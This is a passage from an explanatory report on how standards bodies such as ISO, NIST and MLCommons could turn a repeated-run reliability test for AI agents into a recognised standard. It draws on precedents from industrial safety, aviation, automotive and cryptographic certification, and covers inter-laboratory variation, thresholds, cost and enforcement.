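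### The slower route through ISO

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42, whose voting members are national standards bodies. One of them usually proposes a project, and if enough others support it, a group of experts writes a draft and revises it in response to comments. The national bodies then vote on a nearly finished text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the subcommittee's participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text needs technical changes after that, they vote again. ISO normally allows up to three years for the whole process.

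Three years is longer than the 26 months between the oldest and newest models in the Princeton study. SC 42 can also publish technical specifications and reports, which need less agreement than a full standard but have less standing.

SC 42's existing documents cover parts of the subject. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, lists the qualities of an AI system and places robustness under reliability. It gives buyers and sellers common terms but does not set a number of test runs. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, also from 2023, describes mathematical methods for proving that a network's output stays within limits when its input changes slightly. Such proofs are hard to apply to an agent that reads free text and acts through outside tools. The 42119 series covers AI testing, and its general overview came out in 2025 as a technical specification. None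 of these documents appears to contain a protocol for repeated runs of an agent.

Europe can adopt an ISO standard in full, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. JTC 21's timetable includes assumptions about when supporting ISO and IEC texts will be ready, according to the December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage AI, did not match the AI Act. It therefore requested a new standard, which became EN 18286.

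### Where a result would be accepted

NIST and the international network agree on much of what makes a test credible. They want testers to define what they are measuring, report uncertainty and record their settings. None of the bodies has specified how many times to run an agent, which perturbations to use or how to ask the agent for its confidence.

Suppose a company tests its hiring agent with Inspect, runs each task ten times, publishes error margins and has people check the judge. This would follow most of the network's advice, but the network does not certify products, and the UK institute is not a regulator. In the EU, once the high-risk duties apply, the company could submit the results as evidence under Article 15. It could not claim a presumption of conformity unless a harmonised standard existed for accuracy and robustness and the test met it.

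Certificates have similar limits. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give the company a presumption of conformity with the EU's rules on quality management. Compliance with EN 18286 would, but an American buyer could not learn from it how often the agent treats identical applications differently.

A good test result may not apply in another country if applicants there use another language. In the joint exercise, agent B passed 24% of the tasks in English and 35% in French, while agent A did worse in French than in English. An employer in Paris would need the hiring agent tested on French applications, no matter which body had accepted the English results.

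## How a standards body could turn a protocol into a standard

A standards body would have to write the protocol, try it in several laboratories and decide who may run it before employers in Paris and New York could rely on the same test of a hiring agent. Engineers and regulators have done similar work for factories, aircraft, cars, face recognition and encryption. None of these behaves quite like an agent, so each precedent applies only in part.

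### Industrial safety: stricter limits for worse consequences

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It uses four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which the Princeton researchers offered NIST as a model. According to an IEC overview (2022), engineers use a hazard analysis to decide what a safety function must do, and a risk assessment to decide how dependable it must be. In one example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The valve needs SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150, so the vessel must rupture no more than 1/150 as often as it would without it.

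For functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels are:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure on each demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

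A hospital could reason about an agent in the same way. Suppose the agent processes 100,000 prescription requests a year, and the hospital will tolerate one dangerous mistake in that time. If the agent works alone, its error rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000. If a pharmacist checks every request and catches 99 of every 100 dangerous mistakes, the agent's error rate can be as high as 1 in 1,000, which a laboratory can realistically test.

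The right unit for a failure limit also depends on how often a system is used. An emergency valve may have to work once a year, while an airline's agent might answer 1,000 requests an hour. If that agent failed once in 10,000 requests, the lenient end of SIL 4, it would fail about every ten hours. Engineers therefore limit failures per hour for functions that work constantly. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the SIL 4 range for these functions as a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of failure per hour.

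These numbers don't transfer directly to software. The engineering company itemis explains in its glossary that they apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. Faults in a specification or program have no meaningful probability of this kind, so IEC 61508 instead requires stricter development methods at higher levels. Such faults are common. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which 44% of the failures began in the specification and another 20% in changes made after the system entered service.

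Agents have both kinds of failure. Agent B's failures differ from run to run and look random, although nothing has worn out. Agent A's failures recur on the same tasks, like ordinary bugs. Repeated runs can measure both kinds, but only on the tasks in the test. They also won't reveal a mistake in the airline's refund policy, because an agent that follows the policy perfectly will pass every run.

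AI standards might benefit most from copying the structure of IEC 61508, a general standard on which the IEC has built more specific ones for machinery, the process industry, nuclear power and electric drives. NIST could likewise write a general protocol, and specialists in health or finance could add the tasks and limits for their fields.

### Aircraft software and hazards without a fault

DO-178C is the main standard for software in commercial aircraft. The worst consequence of a failure determines the software's level, and the level determines how much evidence the developer needs. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. For 30 of the 71, someone other than the author must do the checking.

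In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules, but not the only way. A company that chooses DO-178C has to follow it in all applicable respects. When the company changes approved software, it has to analyse the effects and decide what to verify again. A regulator could likewise accept results from a reliability protocol without banning better methods.

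AI agents would need different evidence from aircraft software. Aircraft developers link every requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and to the tests that check that code. Nobody can link an airline's refund policy to particular numbers inside a language model. Agent developers could make such links only for the conventional software around the model, such as a rule that blocks refunds above $500.

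A closer comparison is with cars, where a camera may work exactly as designed and still misread an unusual scene. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from inadequate specification or performance, even if no part is broken. An agent that misunderstands "my money back" fails in this way. Its testers could adopt the standard's practice of searching for dangerous situations that nobody listed at the start, and keep searching after the product goes on sale.

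But ISO 21448 supplies a framework for arguing that a car is safe, not a score that buyers can compare. It is also harder to limit the situations an AI agent faces. A carmaker can restrict a driving system to motorways in daylight, but an airline has no such control over what customers type to its agent, only over the tools the agent can use.

### Two programmes that NIST already runs

NIST has tested face-recognition software for more than twenty years. Developers submit software that fits a fixed interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen. It then publishes how often the software matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Taking part is voluntary, and NIST doesn't set a pass mark. In 2019, it reported that many algorithms made far more false matches for some groups of people than for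 others, a difference that a single average would not have shown.

NIST could test agents the same way, with hidden tasks and separate results for each type of failure. But most leading models run only on their providers' servers, so every test would show the provider some of the hidden tasks. NIST would need new tasks for each round, or an agreement that lets it run the model in isolation.

NIST shares the work of validating cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, with private laboratories. A developer pays an accredited laboratory to test its module against a published standard. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the report and issue a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive information, so developers have a strong reason to pay for the test.

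This division of labour would suit agents, because NIST could not test every airline's deployment itself. But agents would be harder to certify than encryption modules. A laboratory can compare an encryption module's output, bit by bit, with a known correct answer. The certificate covers a fixed version, so it may no longer apply after a security patch. Reviews have sometimes taken more than a year, and a provider might replace an agent's model several times in that period.

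### Drafting the text and the software

A standards body would start by bringing together people who know what goes wrong. NIST has begun to do this for agents in healthcare, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). Stevie Bergman of NIST's AI centre said the agency could run pilots with experts in each field and turn the lessons into guidelines. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, warned that such discussions often become too technical for many of the people whose input is needed.

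The organisers could avoid this by using the first meeting to ask each group about what it knows, without making either choose a formula for consistency. A nurse or a refund clerk can say which mistakes do harm and which requests are equivalent. Developers can explain how to reset a database or inject a timeout.

The draft then has to specify every choice that could change a result, including the number of runs, the time limit, who retries a failed call and what happens to a missing answer. If it said only that "testers should run each task several times", two laboratories could follow it and still run the task a different number of times.

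The standards body should publish working software with the draft. Rabanser and colleagues list reference implementations and shared test suites among the open tasks for the field. A reference implementation turns the text into code that anybody can run, which quickly exposes mismatches between the text and the code. In the Princeton study, for example, the text and the pseudocode differed on whether the agent or the test harness retried failed calls.

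The standard should also come with invented records of agent runs whose correct scores are known. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five runs on a task, the original outcome consistency formula gives 0.04, and the version corrected for the number of runs gives −0.2. If a laboratory's software gave a different result, the laboratory would know the software was faulty before testing a real agent.

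### What a trial across laboratories would measure

Next, the standards body would have several laboratories test the same agents. Measurement scientists use "repeatability" to mean how closely one laboratory's results agree when it repeats a test, and "reproducibility" to mean how closely different laboratories' results agree.

Suppose that one laboratory's results for the airline's agent vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the laboratories' long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two results should then differ by less than these limits 95% of the time:

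same laboratory: 1.96 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.5 points

different laboratories: 1.96 × √2 × √(2² + 4²) ≈ 12.4 points

The √2 accounts for variation in both results. One laboratory could report 78% and another 90% for the same agent without either making a mistake. A buyer comparing two agents should therefore prefer results from the same laboratory, since its practices will often raise or lower both scores together.

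More runs would hardly help. Four times as many runs would halve the variation within each laboratory, if that variation came only from chance, but the limit on the difference between two laboratories would still be 11.4 points. If clearer instructions cut the variation between laboratories from 4 points to 1, the limit would fall to 6.2 points with no extra runs.

The invented figures are realistic. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from six business fields, ran its best agent through the tests three times. The standard deviation was 1.83 points overall and between 1.87 and 4.72 in the individual fields. The paper reports the overall score as 64.41 ± 1.83 and calls this a 95% confidence interval, but 1.83 is only one standard deviation. The 95% interval for an average of three runs should be about ±4.5 points.

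The 2024 pilot by institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore shows how much scores can vary between laboratories, although it did not test an agent. The three institutes' scores on the SQuAD 2.0 reading test had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. On the GSM8K maths problems, the standard deviation was 3.4 points at first and 0.9 after the correction.

Three laboratories are too few for a firm estimate of how much scores vary. If their scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could lie between about 2 and 25. With ten laboratories, the range would narrow to about 3 to 7. The trial should also include a weak agent and a strong one, because scores near 100% have little room to vary. At least one agent should run on an open model with stored weights, so that nobody can change it during the trial.

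Two rounds would be useful. In the first, each laboratory would write its own software from the text alone, and in the second they would all use the reference implementation. If the laboratories agreed only in the second round, the text would still be incomplete.

### Revising, accrediting and reviewing

After the trial, the drafters would correct the instructions that laboratories had read differently and repeat the affected tests. They should publish any remaining variation between laboratories with the standard. A buyer who knows that two laboratories' scores for the same agent can differ by 12 points will not reject an agent for scoring 3 points lower than its rival.

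Accreditation comes later, because assessors need a stable text to judge laboratories against. They would check a laboratory's staff, software and records, then send it a practice case, such as a set of recorded runs with planted rule violations, some severe. A laboratory that missed too many violations would have to improve its judge model or its human checks before it could issue results under the standard.

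Accredited laboratories also need rules that stop sellers from shopping among them for the best result. With the variation in the example, a seller who had five laboratories test the same agent and published only the best result would gain about five points on average. Requiring sellers to register each test before it starts and to disclose its result would remove most of this advantage.

The standard should have a review date from the start. Reviews could be annual, or sooner if most agents reached the top of the scale or a laboratory found a serious error. The standard also needs rules for changing versions. Under certain conditions, the FAA lets companies keep using approved processes based on the previous aircraft software standard, but they can't then claim that the software meets the current one, DO-178C. Every published result for an agent should likewise name the version of the protocol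 used.

### Who decides what is good enough

The people who deal with the consequences of a failure would set the thresholds. A health regulator can set a limit on errors that endanger patients. The airline can decide how many wrongly refused refunds it is willing to correct. An insurer doesn't need a pass mark, because it can adjust its premiums. If an agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and makes a mistake that loses $200 in 1 of every 1,000, the insurer should expect losses of $20,000 a year.

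Princeton University recommends that companies set thresholds for all four properties before they move an agent from a closed trial to real use. A company that later removes human review needs to revisit its thresholds, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Whoever sets a threshold also has to allow for measurement error. For example, results might vary across laboratories with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A buyer with only one result would then have to require a score of about 97% to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 90%. If laboratories' results agreed more closely, the buyer could accept a lower score.

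If a standard has no pass mark, a seller could advertise an agent as "tested to the standard" even though it did badly, and many customers would read this as approval. The rules for using the standard's name should require sellers to give the agent's results, and the version tested, wherever they mention the test.

### A detailed attempt in finance

The most detailed proposal so far is the Agent Reliability Profile, which MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, circulated in September 2026 with researchers from several universities and companies. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, once headed the US agency that supervises national banks. The Profile is a signed document that states the claim about one deployment and the evidence for it.

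Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering. The agent is allowed to read cases, check past transactions, draft an account of the case and recommend a decision. It isn't allowed to close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or send a report to the authorities, and an analyst has to approve every decision. The claim covers two patterns of suspicious behaviour in retail accounts but not sanctions evasion or terrorist financing, so success on ordinary alerts can't justify using the agent for those.

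The Profile rates an agent's independence on a scale from T0, where it can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time. The alert agent's claimed level is T2 because a person approves each important step. Hsu and colleagues would check this claim against the approval records. If analysts almost always approved within seconds and never changed anything, the agent would count as T3, whatever the bank's policy required. Testers could also insert a few wrong proposals, block them from taking effect and count how many the analysts caught. The hospital in the earlier example would need the same test before it assumed that its pharmacist catches 99 mistakes in 100.

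Evidence comes in three levels, and a separate label covers comparable results:

| Evidence | Who does what | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings without running the agent | What the bank believes it has deployed |
| Level 2, validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
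| Level 3, verified | An independent assessor runs the same kind of test | The same, from somebody other than the bank |
| Benchmarked | An independent assessor uses a shared environment and hidden, changing tasks | How the agent compares with others under those conditions |

A bank may have better evidence for one part of the claim than for another, so the overall level is always that of the part with the weakest evidence. If an assessor had verified the agent's permissions but nobody had tested its controls, the Profile would stay at Level 1. A benchmarked result doesn't raise the level, because success in a shared environment is not evidence about the bank's own systems.

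The bank has to set minimum results before the test begins, so that it can't change them after seeing the agent's results. For the alert agent, these minimums include no attempt at a prohibited action and no invented facts in a drafted account. An agent that fails any of them gets no Profile.

However, a minimum requirement of zero failures means little unless the number of runs is also fixed. An agent that invents a fact in 1 of 100 accounts has a 74% chance of passing a test with 30 runs, but only a 5% chance with 300. A bank that wants a Profile would therefore have an incentive to run fewer tests. Hsu and colleagues list the necessary number of runs among their open research questions, so that number would have to come from a protocol.

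In both worked examples, the claim expires within a month, so it needs at least twelve renewals a year. Banks could manage this for many agents only if most renewals were automatic.

The plan for introducing the Profile starts with a shared vocabulary, so that two institutions can describe the same deployment in the same words. Banks would then produce Level 1 Profiles, and the project could stop there if these proved expensive or useless. Level 2 tests would follow, then rules for independent assessors and finally a shared benchmark. Hsu and colleagues have not yet reported results from real deployments or set rules for who qualifies as an assessor. The Profile is a promising format for reporting evidence, but nobody has shown that it predicts which agents will cause trouble.

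### What could give a voluntary standard force

Procurement is probably the quickest route. A government department or large company can refuse to consider an agent that has no test report, as US agencies do with unvalidated encryption. The buyer doesn't need a new law, and the seller can use the same report for other customers. Small buyers have less bargaining power, but they could ask to see a report that already exists.

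An audit law can require an outside auditor without specifying what the auditor should measure, and a recognised protocol could supply those measures. Whether the audit laws in Illinois and California would lead auditors to test an ordinary business agent this way depends on which companies and risks the laws cover. California's 2025 law on frontier AI concerns catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so it gives an auditor little reason to count an agent's wrong refunds. Legislators who want audits to cover everyday reliability could name a specific version of the standard as one acceptable method.

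The airline and its supplier could agree in their contract on the tasks, the minimum results, the laboratory and the changes that require a new test. They would also need to agree on what happens if the agent falls below the minimum, such as a repair period, a lower price or the right to cancel. Without a standard, they would have to write the whole test into the contract, and a dispute about a bad result could turn into a dispute about the test method.

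Liability could make the standard matter even to companies that never agreed to it. According to the IEC, safety regulators already use international standards to judge what is reasonable. A court might likewise consider it unreasonable for an airline to ignore a widely used reliability test. But passing the test would not cancel a customer's claim. Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, which would still have been wrong if the chatbot had scored well on average.

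The same record could also hurt the company. If a test showed that the agent refused two of five valid refunds and the airline deployed it anyway, a customer's lawyer could seek the report as evidence. Some companies may therefore prefer not to test. A requirement from buyers, insurers or regulators would give them a stronger reason to do so.

### Would developers train agents to pass?

Critics expect developers to optimise agents for any test that affects sales. Rabanser and colleagues share this concern and warn that a better score could create false confidence if the underlying failures remain. They also fear that companies will treat a good score as enough reason to deploy an agent.

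Hidden and changing tasks make it harder to train for the test, though some training of this kind would be welcome. An agent that learns to check a reservation after every change has become more reliable, whatever the developer's motive. The test is useful if higher scores lead to fewer failures in use, and a standards body could check this by comparing the test results of many deployments with their later incident rates. If scores rose for two years while incidents stayed as common, the test would have stopped measuring what users need. Companies would have to report incidents in a common form for this comparison, which few now have a reason to do.

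### Is it too early for a standard?

The original error in Princeton's consistency formula is the best argument for waiting. Standards bodies are also still working on older technology. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said at the event GovCIO Media covered that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate earlier systems that make predictions. The current version of the aircraft software standard dates from December 2011, and an agent standard left unrevised for as long would be useless.

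An early standard can specify what testers record without settling every formula. If laboratories publish the outcome of each run, anyone can recalculate the consistency score after somebody finds an error, but they can't recover runs that the laboratory never made. If the standards body waits, each company will choose its own method, and the results can't later be combined into a common record over time. These are good reasons to standardise the records and the basic procedure first, and to label less settled measures as experimental.

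### Cost and the influence of large firms

The Princeton protocol needs at least 12 runs of each task: five under normal conditions, five with different wording, one with tool faults and one with a changed environment. For 100 tasks, that makes 1,200 runs, which would cost roughly $2,200 at the average price Princeton paid for its agent leaderboard, about $1.84 a run. Monthly renewals would bring this to about $26,500 a year. Agents that work for hours would cost far more, and these figures don't include building a realistic test environment or paying people to check the judge.

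A small company could save money if the supplier tested the core product and the company tested only its own changes. Industrial firms do something similar when they buy sensors and controllers that already conform to IEC 61508. But the saving has limits. Hsu and colleagues argue that every deployed combination needs its own Profile, because separate capabilities can create new risks when an agent uses them together. A standard could also lower costs by requiring less testing for an agent that only drafts letters than for one that moves money. Public funds could pay for shared test tasks and software.

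Large firms would still have an advantage in writing the standard, because they can send staff to every meeting and supply the computing power for trials. They might favour easy tests that their agents already pass, or expensive ones that smaller rivals can't afford. Open meetings help only those who have time to attend. Publishing the trial records would be a stronger safeguard, because a university or a small firm could then calculate who would gain from a proposed rule. The standards body could also pay for some participants' time and limit how many votes one industry holds.

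### Political changes and private alternatives

NIST's AI centre used to be called the AI Safety Institute, and a future government could change its priorities as well as its name. A standard that depended on one office could lose its staff or its purpose after an election. Regulators can also remove a use for the standard, as US banking agencies did in April 2026 when they left agents out of their guidance on model risk. A government therefore shouldn't be the standard's only owner. If the text and software had an open licence and laboratories in several countries could run the test, the work could continue elsewhere.

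Some people therefore ask why a government should take part at all. Private bodies can move faster. MLCommons circulated its draft six months after the Princeton researchers asked NIST for a protocol, and NIST had not published one by then. A privately written standard can also have public authority, since RTCA and EUROCAE, which wrote DO-178C, are not regulators.

But speed is less useful if private bodies produce incompatible tests. Private publishers also often charge for their standards, which can limit access. ISO sells the text on car safety for 227 Swiss francs, which is little for a carmaker but an obstacle for a student who wants to check a formula. A private body could write the first draft and maintain the software. NIST, which sells no agents, would be more useful where independence matters most: organising the trial across laboratories, keeping the hidden tasks and accrediting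 the testers. It has done all three kinds of work before.
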